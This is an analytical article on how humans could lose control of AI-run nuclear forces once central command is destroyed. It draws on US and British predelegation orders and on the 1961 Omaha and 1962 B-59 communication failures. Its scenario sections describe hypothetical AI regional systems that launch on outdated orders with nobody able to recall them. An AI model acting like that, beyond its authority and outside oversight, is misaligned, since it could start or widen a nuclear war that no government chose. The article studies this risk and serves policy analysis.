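# Loss of human control over AI-run nuclear forces after central command is destroyed

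## How nuclear command works and what an AI-run arsenal would be

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links that a state's leaders use to learn of an attack and direct their nuclear forces. A state that relies on nuclear weapons to deter attack has to decide what those forces should do if its leaders die before they can give orders. States commonly give lower commands backup channels for receiving orders, instructions to follow until orders arrive, and sometimes permission to act alone. So far, people have staffed those lower commands. If AI systems ran them, they could continue a nuclear war after the government they served was gone, each acting on old orders and its own assessment of events, with nobody left who could call them off.

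An AI-run arsenal is a nuclear force in which AI systems assess, decide or execute without a human having to act each time. No such arsenal is known to exist, but armed forces use AI in parts of nuclear command, and a few strategists have argued for automatic retaliation. The difficulty such a force would raise grows out of one that planners have faced with human crews since the 1950s.

### From warning to termination

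The fullest public description of nuclear command is the American one. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists five functions the Pentagon assigns to it: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces and managing them day to day. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) distinguishes command and control, which is the president's exercise of authority, from NC3, which is the equipment, people and procedures that carry it out.

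In a crisis these functions are carried out in sequence. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch within minutes, ground radars track the missile, and operators judge whether the warning is real. The president consults and decides, and an order goes down the chain of command to the crews, who carry it out. Ending the exchange also takes an order. The American scheme treats termination as part of force direction, along with execution and the disabling of weapons. Like an order to fire, an order to stop depends on a working link and a sender whom the crews have reason to obey.

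Decapitation is an attack that kills the leadership or cuts it off from its forces. It threatens the whole sequence because so much of it depends on a few people. Sensors may keep sending reports that no one is there to read. Crews may have working weapons but no instructions, or an order to fire that no one can cancel. Leaders also have very little time to decide. By 1957 the Soviet Union had a missile that could reach the continental United States in under thirty minutes. The political scientist Nathan Orlando thinks that hypersonic weapons and radar evasion could cut the time for a decision to three minutes. His article in the journal *Survival* is the subject of RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian-language news report from 2026.

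### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear weapons must always work when the president properly orders their use, and must never go off by accident or without that order. Cortino and Murphy call this a difficult balance between two opposed outcomes. Most measures that help meet one requirement make the other harder to meet.

Splitting a nuclear force among independent commands makes retaliation more likely, but it also raises the risk of a wrongful launch. Suppose a state has five commands, each able to fire without the others and each with a 50 per cent chance of surviving an enemy's first strike. The chance that at least one survives to retaliate is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a single command. If each command also has a 1 per cent chance of firing wrongly during a crisis, the chance of at least one wrongful launch is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent, nearly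 five times the figure for a single command. These numbers are invented, and the calculations assume that the commands fail independently. Five copies of the same AI model probably would not, because whatever misled one copy would tend to mislead the rest (a correlated failure). Wrongful launches might then happen less often but would involve several commands at once.

In practice, planners balance "always" against "never" largely by separating authority from capability. Authority is permission to use a weapon, and capability is the physical power to use it, including any codes. A president has authority but cannot personally launch anything, while a crew may have a working missile but no authority to fire it. If planners give the two to different people, no one person can start a war. But if the people with authority are killed, the remaining capability is either useless or unsupervised,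 depending on what the planners arranged beforehand. An AI-run arsenal could weaken this separation. If a system stores its permission as a condition in software and also holds whatever codes the weapon needs, a mistaken judgement that the condition has been met is enough to make it fire.

States guard against decapitation with backup communication links, successors and delegated authority. The United States keeps fixed, mobile and airborne command posts, along with partly redundant satellites, cables and phone lines. In the early 1960s it developed a missile-borne transmitter to broadcast launch orders if leaders could no longer send them. Cortino and Murphy acknowledge that experts often doubt how much of this network would survive a real attack, and backup links don't help if nobody is left to send orders.

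Nuclear command therefore needs successors. Shanahan describes how American doctrine places continuity of government alongside NC3 in a wider set of leadership functions. A successor must be alive, know that he or she is now in charge, and convince the forces of it, possibly within minutes and over damaged communication links.

Delegation is permission given in advance for a lower command to use weapons under stated conditions. Its appeal is that it can remain in force after all leaders and communication links are lost. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the Soviet system Perimeter worked this way, passing launch authority to a lower official if it could not reach the leadership during an attack. The drawback is that the central command makes its decision before it knows the facts and may be unable to reverse it.

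### What control means

Control of nuclear forces is the power to start, limit, redirect and stop their use. The central authority is the person or body whose order makes nuclear use lawful and who can also order it to end. The four powers can fail separately. If a government's order to fire reaches its forces but its order to stop does not, the government has lost much of its control, even though the forces obeyed every order they received.

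A more general account puts some pressure on this definition. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on the subject seldom define what people are supposed to lose. They define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them, where the outcome is not a foregone conclusion. An *entity* sets the goals and a *system* is whatever it uses to reach them. Control then needs four things:

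- The entity can set goals and re-set them as circumstances change.
- The system runs a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention.
- The system has enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it, which the authors call requisite variety, a term from cybernetics.
- The goals of the subsystems are sufficiently aligned with those of the whole.

The two accounts mostly agree if we treat the central authority as the entity and its forces as the system. Redirecting and stopping are both ways of re-setting a goal. But the list of four powers omits sensing, which it should include. A president with a working transmitter can order the forces to stop without knowing what they have done, but cannot then tell what is left to limit or whether anyone obeyed. So the power to stop has to include some means of finding out. Chin and colleagues would also ask whether the government got what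 it wanted, since a government that could halt its missiles at will might still lose its cities. The narrower meaning of control is enough for the question of who can direct the weapons, so long as nobody mistakes the ability to recall them for safety in general.

Their account is most useful for cases in which the goal-setter dies. Their examples of a complete loss of control include a truck driver who dies in a crash, and so can no longer set goals, and a government that still exists but cannot convene. Decapitation can produce either condition. In both cases, a successor whom the forces accept may be able to restore control, if the entity that sets the goals is the office and not the person who held it.

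An AI-run arsenal can be in good working order after humans have lost control of it. A regional system is an AI system that runs the nuclear forces of one area under the central authority. After its leaders die, it may still have working sensors, enough weapons and exactly the goal they gave it, but nobody can change that goal any more. Chin and colleagues use a thermostat as their example of a system that pursues a goal without setting one, and a thermostat will go on heating a house after the owner's death. Control can be lost this way without the AI being disobedient or ambitious. Chin and colleagues also make the wider point that people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

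They also find that capacity and alignment tend to conflict, since rules that keep a subsystem aligned usually reduce what it can do. If a regional system has enough freedom to fight on after the capital is lost, it can also do things the capital would never have ordered. This is close to the always/never dilemma, though the reasoning behind it is different.

### Where AI stands in nuclear command in 2026

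Decision-support software detects, sorts, summarises or recommends, but a person has the authority to launch. All the AI that public sources report in nuclear command is decision support.

Most of the evidence concerns the United States. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the AI in these systems as narrow, built for single tasks such as predicting equipment failures or spotting anomalies. Early-warning software applies fixed rules to identify a missile launch and passes the result to human operators. A tool called Pathfinder, at the joint US-Canadian air defence command, combines data from more than 300 sensors. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks, and that a Pentagon technology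 unit has since announced plans to combine warning data from many sources. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that a human would stay "in the loop" for presidential decisions both to initiate and to terminate nuclear use.

Specialists disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear command. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. But participants in the workshop behind the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) broadly agreed that AI was already there, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Much of the disagreement seems to be about definitions, since the workshop's definition of AI included old rule-based programs and Shanahan seems to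 have had newer systems in mind. The participants also thought much of the American equipment was too old to run modern AI, and they knew of no agreed US guidance for judging proposals to add it.

Accounts from 2026 suggest that AI is moving slowly into nuclear command. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials discussed where AI is "starting to creep into" command and early warning. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September, treats integration as under way without adequate safeguards. But the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that nuclear uses were a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, with some progress in protecting nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from cyberattack.

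Much less is public about other countries. Britain, France and China have, like the United States, endorsed human control over nuclear use, but a pledge is poor evidence of what a government has installed. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) treats human launch authority as a broad principle that still needs operational safeguards. Russia is the country that Schwartz and Horowitz worry about, but they present automated Russian launch as a possibility, without claiming that a programme exists. Too little seems to be public about India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea to say anything useful about AI in their nuclear command. No AI-run arsenal is known in any of these countries, which is good reason to think that none is in ordinary service but, given the secrecy, weaker reason to think that nobody has studied one.

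The main argument for such a system is that it would make retaliation certain. An enemy gains nothing by killing a state's leaders if it knows that retaliation will follow even when part of the command system has failed. Orlando sets out this argument in order to reject it, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for an American version of the system. Schwartz and Horowitz add a less defensive motive. A state that invades a neighbour might threaten nuclear use against anyone who intervenes. Such threats are ordinarily hard to believe because carrying them out would be suicidal, but automation might make them more credible. In both cases, a state would want the system partly because it is hard to stop.

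### Advice as the nearer danger

Shanahan thinks automated launch is the better understood risk and relatively easy to prohibit. He worries more about AI that shapes what leaders believe. An error in one model can spread to others that rely on its output, and people under pressure tend to over-trust machines. Much of the AI that matters may also be outside nuclear command, in intelligence analysis or conventional forces, so a president weighing a nuclear decision may not know that AI contributed to the briefing. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a 2026 study for the British foreign ministry, lends some support to this. It found that non-nuclear command was becoming faster, more connected and more vulnerable, and warned against over-reliance on automated tools.

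Warning systems gave false alarms of nuclear attack well before modern AI. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland reported a Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty after its signals bounced off the rising Moon. In September 1983 a Soviet system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false because a real first strike would have involved far more. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," he later said, as quoted in Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* Orlando cites both episodes to argue for keeping people in charge. They partly support him, but Petrov's remark suggests that another officer might have passed the warning on, and participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop cited research in which people follow machine instructions despite visible reasons not to.

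Recent evidence of the danger of unverified AI assessments is patchier than some accounts imply. Agahi cites the strike on a school in Minab during the 2026 war with Iran as an example, but according to Arab News, the United States has not disclosed whether AI played any part in it. *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, an October 2026 article in The Western Journal, a partisan outlet, describes a case that fits better, if accurate. It says that, according to the Pentagon, an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons and nearly led US forces to board it.

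Shanahan's ordering of the risks seems right for the next few years, since advisory systems exist and AI-run arsenals do not. But the two risks are partly related. A leader who believes a false warning may hastily delegate authority to lower commands. An officer who has lost contact with the capital, and whose only information about the war comes from a machine, may have only nominal control over the decision.

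### The scenario in six steps

Picture a state with several regional systems, and an enemy that strikes its capital.

1. **The centre hands down authority in advance.** It permits each regional system to use weapons under stated conditions, and supplies the capability to do so. If it gave permission and withheld the codes, the sequence would end here.
2. **Contact fails.** The cause might be the attack itself, jamming, a cut cable or a software fault. From the region these can look much the same.
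3. **A regional system infers that the centre is gone.** It hears nothing, and its builders must have settled what it does then, which is its default on silence. The inference may be correct. It may also be wrong, with the leaders alive and trying to get through.
4. **It acts on old orders.** Planners wrote them for the war they expected. The leaders may have agreed a ceasefire an hour after the link broke, or the attack may have come from a different country.
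5. **The regional systems' actions diverge.** One received the last update and another did not, and each sees only its own damage. A system in the north may hold fire while one in the south launches, and the enemy, who sees a single country, answers both.
6. **Nobody can recall them.** Perhaps no one with authority is alive. A successor may be alive and have no link, or have a link and no way of proving who he or she is. For a ballistic missile already in flight, the question comes too late.

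A human commander at the third or fourth step can hesitate, try to reach a neighbouring command, or decide that an order no longer makes sense. Whether a regional system would do anything similar depends on what its builders planned for and how it behaves in a war they could rehearse only in simulation.

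## American and British orders for nuclear use when the leader is dead

The United States and Britain have both written orders for their nuclear forces to follow after the leader's death. Much more is publicly known about the American orders, largely because the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, spent years pressing for their release.

### The American orders from 1950 to 1964

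In 1950 General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, Strategic Air Command, argued that senior officers must be able to act if a Soviet surprise attack destroyed Washington. President Truman had not given anyone permission to do so. Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning* reports that Truman was willing to use atomic bombs but refused to define the circumstances in advance. The armed forces also had no atomic bombs that year, because the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held all of the country's almost 300.

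LeMay got around this through an informal arrangement with General Robert Montague, who commanded an atomic weapons base in New Mexico. Feaver and Geers report in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that LeMay later believed he had gained the authority in practice. On that understanding, he would have judged for himself when Washington had been lost and then attacked the Soviet Union. No known presidential order backed or limited the arrangement.

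The military soon took custody of the bombs themselves. Truman released the first nine complete weapons in April 1951, assigning them personally to the Air Force chief of staff. By 1959 the armed forces held about two thirds of a stockpile of some 12,300 weapons.

Over the same years President Eisenhower began to delegate authority to use nuclear weapons. In April 1956 he approved their use in air defence without a specific order from him, and in May 1957 he approved a much broader authorisation. Officials took until late 1959 to turn it into instructions he would accept. Burr (2001), a historian at the National Security Archive, writes that Eisenhower tightened the drafts himself and insisted that only six or seven top commanders read them. Those commanders, who included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, could act only if there was no time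 to get a decision from the president or his successor. They could then use nuclear weapons to defend American territory, to defend American forces abroad against a major attack by Soviet or Chinese forces, or to retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States.

Eisenhower limited the commanders' authority to retaliate in several ways. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the commander could retaliate only against "the enemy identified as responsible for the attack", and his authority lapsed as soon as he could reach the president. The Joint Chiefs' parallel *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. It also let him assume that the United States had been attacked once he had tried every means of communication and failed.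 Eisenhower did not want the commanders to pass their authority further down without his approval.

James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, found weaknesses in the wording of an August 1958 draft of the order, which the president had not yet approved. The draft allowed commanders to presume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese. In *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, Lay asked whether such a craft might belong to a Middle Eastern country. He also warned that permission to strike attacking forces inside Soviet territory, which the draft classed as defence, could amount to retaliation if the weapons had a long range. And he doubted that a phrase about enemies "within effective enemy striking range" meant anything now that ballistic missiles could cross oceans.

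President Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in force. In March 1964 President Johnson approved an updated version, by then code-named "Furtherance", on the understanding that it was basically the same. That September his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, described four situations in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964).

| Situation | Duty to contact the president first | Permitted target |
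|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US through air or space | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Every effort consistent with preserving the command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

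Commanders had the most freedom where the explosions would hit only military forces, far from cities. According to the National Security Archive, the ban on striking the Soviet Union in response to an attack on forces abroad was meant to keep a clash over somewhere like Berlin from automatically becoming a general nuclear war. But the instructions did little to distinguish conventional from nuclear attacks on those forces. If Soviet bloc armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

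The plan for whom to call also conflicted with the law on presidential succession. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, cites an aide's notes of the meeting at which the Joint Chiefs briefed Johnson on the new version of the orders. Power was to pass from the president to the vice president and then to the secretary of defence. But there was no vice president in March 1964, and by law the Speaker of the House came next. If Johnson had died, a commander following the plan could have taken orders from the secretary of defence when the Speaker was the lawful successor.

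### What the 1968 revision corrected

On 14 October 1968 the secretary of defence, Clark Clifford, asked Johnson to change the orders. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968), Clifford told him that the existing orders required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if anyone attacked the United States. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, said of these orders, "This was dangerous." Clifford proposed that the response could be limited and directed at only one country, and that commanders should answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Commanders would also receive a separate guide to American nuclear agreements with other countries. The military chiefs agreed to the changes, and Johnson approved them the next day.

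Burr concludes that the older orders required full retaliation against both countries, even if the attack was conventional or accidental and no matter which country was responsible. Clifford's recorded words support a slightly weaker claim. He cited the possibility of a small or accidental attack as a reason to change the orders, but he did not say that the orders addressed one. They probably did not distinguish between attacks by size or cause, so a commander who followed them exactly would have launched everything in every case. The 1964 text might settle the matter, but the government has blacked out nearly all of it.

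The inclusion of China is harder to explain. Eisenhower's instructions confined retaliation to the enemy responsible, and Bundy's summary named only the Soviet Union. Officials may have changed the text between 1964 and 1968, since they exchanged papers about it for much of that time. A more likely explanation is the general war plan that the commanders would have carried out. The first version, from 1960, sent a massive attack against China as well as the Soviet bloc, and by one estimate would have killed 104 million Chinese and 108 million Soviet citizens. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, objected that this was unfair to China if it had done nothing. A later version allowed the president to spare particular countries, but somebody still had to give that order. Burr infers that the 1964 instructions contained nothing explicit to spare China when the president was dead.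 If he is right, a commander with authority to retaliate against the Soviet Union would have set off a plan that struck both countries, and Bundy and Clifford both described the same orders correctly.

Suppose that in 1967 a Soviet missile, launched by accident, had destroyed Washington. Once the head of Strategic Air Command had confirmed a nuclear explosion and failed to find a living president, the orders, as Clifford described them, would have required him to launch an all-out attack on the Soviet Union and also to attack China, which had no part in the strike. The Soviet government, which had not meant to start a war, would then have had every reason to fight one. All this could have happened without anyone disobeying or misreading anything. The orders suited a war in which Moscow and Beijing fought as one bloc, any attack on Washington was the start of a total war, and the United States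 was far stronger. But by 1968 the Soviet Union could devastate the United States in reply, and NATO had given up the idea of an automatic nuclear response.

Shoup made his objection in 1960, and the war plan took account of it within a few years. The standing orders did not catch up until 1968, although the government was intact and the telephones worked throughout. Secrecy was probably one reason for the delay. Burr notes that even people writing top secret studies on the vulnerability of nuclear command could not discuss the advance orders, so those best placed to notice the mismatch may not have known about it. The new orders took effect only after the Pentagon briefed the commanders on 4 November, three weeks after Johnson had approved them.

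With software, a government could send a revised order to all its regional systems in seconds, as long as it could reach them. But software would not help anyone notice sooner that the old order was wrong, and that was the step that took eight years. If the links failed partway through an update, one region would hold the 1964 orders and a neighbouring region the 1968 ones, and both sets would be properly authenticated.

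Feaver and Geers report that the government planned to revoke some or all of the American delegations in 1976, and that nobody outside the government knows whether any remain. In 1998, the Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said some elements still existed. The White House declined to comment.

### The British letters of last resort

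Each British prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each submarine that carries nuclear missiles, with instructions for what to do if a nuclear war has destroyed the government. The letter stays locked in a safe on board. Presumably no commander has ever read one, and officials destroy it unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

No British government has published a letter of last resort, which gives a submarine commander the prime minister's orders. Historians and former officials usually describe four options for the commander: retaliate, do not retaliate, use their own judgement, or place the submarine under the command of an ally such as the United States or Australia. A prime minister may be free to write something else.

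These options leave the commander very different amounts to decide. A letter that forbids retaliation leaves him little. If the letter orders retaliation, he may still have to work out who attacked and whether the war is already over. If it sends him to an ally, he has to find one with a working government and a use for him. A prime minister who tells him to use his own judgement delegates the entire decision, perhaps in the belief that an officer who can see the aftermath will decide better than a politician imagining it beforehand. In every case, the commander must first be satisfied that no government is left to ask.

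The American orders could remain in force under a later president, and twice did so with little change. A British letter is in force for a shorter time, so it is less likely to rest on forgotten assumptions about the world. But the American commanders knew their instructions in advance, while a British commander first reads his after the prime minister who could have explained it is dead. Eisenhower had the Pentagon brief the American commanders in person, so that all would be "of one mind as to the letter and the spirit".

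The existence of the British letters is public but their contents are secret, so a prime minister can privately forbid retaliation without weakening the deterrent. Secrecy did not provide this advantage for Furtherance. It would be hard to reproduce in an AI-run arsenal, because engineers would have to test how a regional system behaved under its orders, and many people would then know whether it would fire.

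### The case for delegation and against it

Feaver and Geers start from the always/never dilemma, which is that nuclear weapons must always work when ordered and never be used without authorization. They add a third requirement, civilian control. They argue that delegation protects the "always" requirement at almost no cost, since no state can afford communications that would survive every possible attack. They also argue that it keeps the chain of command legal, because the president has given the order in advance and can make it as narrow or as broad as he likes.

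Feaver and Geers compare delegation favourably with two alternatives. Presidential succession is slow, and few of the officials in line would know how to manage a nuclear war. Devolution, in which command passes automatically down through the secretary of defence to the most senior surviving officer, is legally doubtful and risks what they call "multiple presidents". If communications came back and then failed again, several people might each believe they were in charge. Delegation avoids some of this, since a commander with delegated authority knows that he must give it back when a president reappears. Feaver and Geers admit, though, that handing it back would be difficult in a fast-moving crisis.

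The main argument against delegating launch authority in advance is that the delegate must already hold everything needed to launch, since a lock whose code only the president held would defeat the purpose. Anyone who can launch on real authority can therefore make an unauthorised launch look genuine to the crews below. The arrangement is safe only as long as the commanders are honest about its terms. The instructions are also hard to draft, because narrow ones fail in circumstances that nobody foresaw, and broad ones give an officer more freedom with nuclear weapons than most governments would want. Feaver and Geers find delegation easier to defend for air defence, where the weapons are useful only for minutes and would explode mostly in American and Canadian airspace.

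In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), the political scientist Paul Bracken argued that in a serious alert, authority and weapons spread outward to many commanders, and the central command works more like a safety catch that holds them all back. He thought it misleading to picture the president as the person with his finger on the trigger. This arrangement helps deterrence, because an enemy who destroys the capital cannot count on paralysing the forces and may instead release them. It is also dangerous, because losing the central command leaves several commanders with the means to fight and nobody to coordinate their retaliation or make peace.

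Bracken's picture is the better guide to an AI-run arsenal, because it directs attention to what happens after the first launch.

### Interpreting an order and refusing it

A human delegate can work out what an order means in unforeseen circumstances, and can also refuse to carry it out.

Eisenhower's commanders would have had to decide which enemy was responsible, whether an assault was "major", and whether the president was really out of reach. An AI regional system could probably do some of this. Language models can apply written instructions to unfamiliar cases, and one given the 1964 orders might detect that China had not attacked anybody. Its builders would still have to decide whether it should follow the orders' wording or their apparent purpose. Following the wording would repeat the mistake that Clifford corrected, while following the purpose would let the system depart from its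 orders based on its own interpretation, with nobody left to check it.

Refusal is harder to build into an automated system. Engineers can list conditions under which it must hold fire, but that list is another order central command wrote in advance, whereas a person who refuses to fire uses their own judgement. An AI model trained to decline harmful requests might also decline an order to launch, but a state that automated its arsenal to make retaliation certain would treat that as a defect and try to train it out.

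A similar difficulty arises when orders permit nuclear use without requiring it. Eisenhower's instructions authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons, so an officer who held fire might not have disobeyed any order. Software with permission to fire also needs a way to decide whether to fire, and whatever its builders supply is in effect a command. If a regional system followed the British option of leaving the decision to the commander, the decision would fall to the people who had trained the system.

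People acting independently do not always show restraint. In 1957 LeMay told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing their aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground, which went well beyond retaliation. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst, said in Papers Past's *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* that in 1960 a major in South Korea, with 12 aircraft each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb, felt he could order them to attack Russia and China. Ellsberg's word is the only evidence for this. If it is true, Eisenhower's limits on who could act did not constrain an officer who had the bombs.

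## Mistaking silence for attack in 1961 and 1962

Standing orders like Eisenhower's take effect only after someone decides that the leaders are dead or out of reach, and the main evidence is usually that nobody answers. But communication links also fail for ordinary reasons. An American headquarters in 1961 and a Soviet submarine in 1962 lost contact during a crisis and had to work out whether a war had started.

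### Four minutes in Omaha

At about five in the morning on 24 November 1961, a signal board at Strategic Air Command's underground headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska, showed a fault in the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), the Arctic radars that watched for Soviet missiles. The duty officers knew that an enemy might well start a war by destroying the radars. When they tried to call air defence headquarters at Colorado Springs, those lines were dead too. Fryklund (1962) described the incident in *4-Minute Nightmare*, published in the Washington Star the following April.

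Either an attack had begun or the equipment had failed, and both seemed unlikely. The Berlin crisis was at its height, but American intelligence had seen no Soviet preparations for a strike. It also judged that the Soviet Union could only wound the United States and would ensure its own destruction by trying. The equipment had so many duplicate circuits that in theory nothing could cut them all at once. Soviet missiles could land within 15 minutes of crossing the Arctic, so General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, did not wait for an explanation. He ordered every bomber on alert, already loaded with hydrogen bombs, to move to the runway and be ready to take off.

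Accounts differ on how the doubt ended. According to Fryklund, the links came back after slightly more than four minutes and showed that nobody had hit the radars or Colorado Springs. Power let the bombers carry on to the runways to be safe, then returned them to routine alert. In the Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*, headquarters instead radioed a B-52 bomber flying near Thule, the radar site in Greenland, and the crew called the radar station and reported no attack. Alan Phillips, who compiled the list, explains in an introduction published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation that where sources disagree he follows political scientist Scott Sagan's history of nuclear accidents, *The Limits of Safety*. The two versions are compatible if the bomber's report arrived while the links were still down. Sagan's sourcing makes the radio call credible, and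 the Pentagon, keen to show the public that its safeguards worked, may have given Fryklund a tidied account.

The accounts agree more closely about the cause. The backup lines "all ran together at one point", as Fryklund put it, and later writers place that point in Colorado, but they differ on what failed there. Phillips blames an overheated motor at a relay station. Disaster-Wise's *DEFCON Diaries* (2014) blames a telephone technician's mistake at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road, and Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* blames a switch belonging to the telephone company AT&T. The Pentagon refused to publish the exact cause at the time, so all three explanations may be guesses.

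Ray's official *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* does not mention the November failure, but its detailed description of the network shows how the redundancy could fail. Thule had two separate routes to the south. One was an undersea cable to Newfoundland, followed by a chain of microwave relays through New York, Georgia and Texas. The other, which had come into full use only ten weeks before the failure, bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and on to Labrador. Both routes ended at Colorado Springs, and the display in Omaha got nearly all its radar data from the one in Colorado Springs. A break between the two cities could therefore cut off the radar data and the telephones together, however many routes crossed the Arctic.

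To the officers in Omaha, silent radars and a silent headquarters looked like two signs of attack that supported each other, but one broken relay had caused both. The mistake did no harm because Power had chosen a step he could reverse. Even if he had ordered the bombers into the air, they would have turned back unless they received a further order to proceed, and Fryklund estimated that this left at least two hours for checking.

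### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Peninsula for Cuba on 1 October 1962. Each carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead roughly as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy did not know about the warheads. By 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships had surrounded one of the submarines, B-59. Its batteries were nearly flat, the temperature in most compartments was 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting from the heat and foul air. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff in Moscow.

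The Americans were dropping practice depth charges, about the size of hand grenades, as a signal to surface. Washington had sent the Soviet Foreign Ministry a description of this signal three days earlier, but according to the National Security Archive (2012), the submarine commanders say they never received it. One of the American captains later conceded that the charges might have sounded very different to the crew below.

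Witnesses disagree about what Savitsky did next. The best-known account is from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board, and appears in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. In his account, the submarine was submerged and had been pursued for about four hours when Savitsky sent for the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to make it ready, shouting, "Maybe the war has already started up there". Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

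In *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Arkhipov (1997) places the danger after the submarine had surfaced and mentions no nuclear order. American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, dazzled the men on it with searchlights and fired their cannon. Arkhipov says Savitsky might have dived on instinct, and once under water nobody would have stopped to ask whether the aircraft had been shooting at the submarine or past it. But Savitsky was too blinded to give any order, and when he could see again it was clear that the shots were going wide.

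A third version comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines and was not there. In his account, as the National Security Archive (2022) reports it, Savitsky believed that war had begun, called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signaller and his equipment were blocking the stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling and called the captain back. The order never reached the torpedo officer.

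Later writers have combined or embellished these stories. According to The American Scholar's review of *Nuclear Folly*, the historian Serhii Plokhy describes two moments of danger, and Arkhipov's success in the first lasted only until the submarine surfaced. Peace News repeats the popular version, in which three officers had to agree and Arkhipov refused. Orlov's printed recollection describes a consultation, with no vote and no refusal.

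The testimony is weak on the points that matter most. Arkhipov is the only witness to events on the tower who has spoken publicly, and he had a motive to leave the order out because he was defending the navy against a newspaper article about the incident. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, reported that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order, yet one of them, Ketov, told an interviewer ten years later that Savitsky had. The historian Sergey Radchenko, in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls the whole story "contradictory oral history" and endorses a colleague's view that the chance of nuclear war was "exceedingly small". He may well be right about the chance of war, but Savitsky probably did give an order of some kind, since several men who served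 on board eventually described one. Their memories cannot show how close the crew came to carrying it out.

The captains' authority to use the torpedo is also unclear. According to the National Security Archive's account from 2012, they had spoken instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull. But on another of the submarines, B-130, an officer responsible for the weapon told the captain, Nikolai Shumkov, that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. Either the crews had different instructions or they understood the same ones differently. Shumkov had ordered the torpedo prepared in order to impress his political officer, but he told his subordinates that he did not intend to fire it "because we would go up with it if we did". A regional system would not hold back to avoid its own destruction unless its builders designed it to.

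The evidence that B-59 was cut off is much stronger than the evidence for its captain's order. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, counts unreliable communications among the pressures that might have led the commanders to consider using their nuclear weapons. Arkhipov recalled that they followed events from scraps of American public radio and learned only back at base how close the two countries had come to war. Yet Savitsky should have read very little into the silence, since a submarine hiding under water is often out of contact and the Americans hunting B-59 were helping to keep it submerged. If anything suggested war, it was the explosions, and he had not received the message that explained them.

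### How much silence proves

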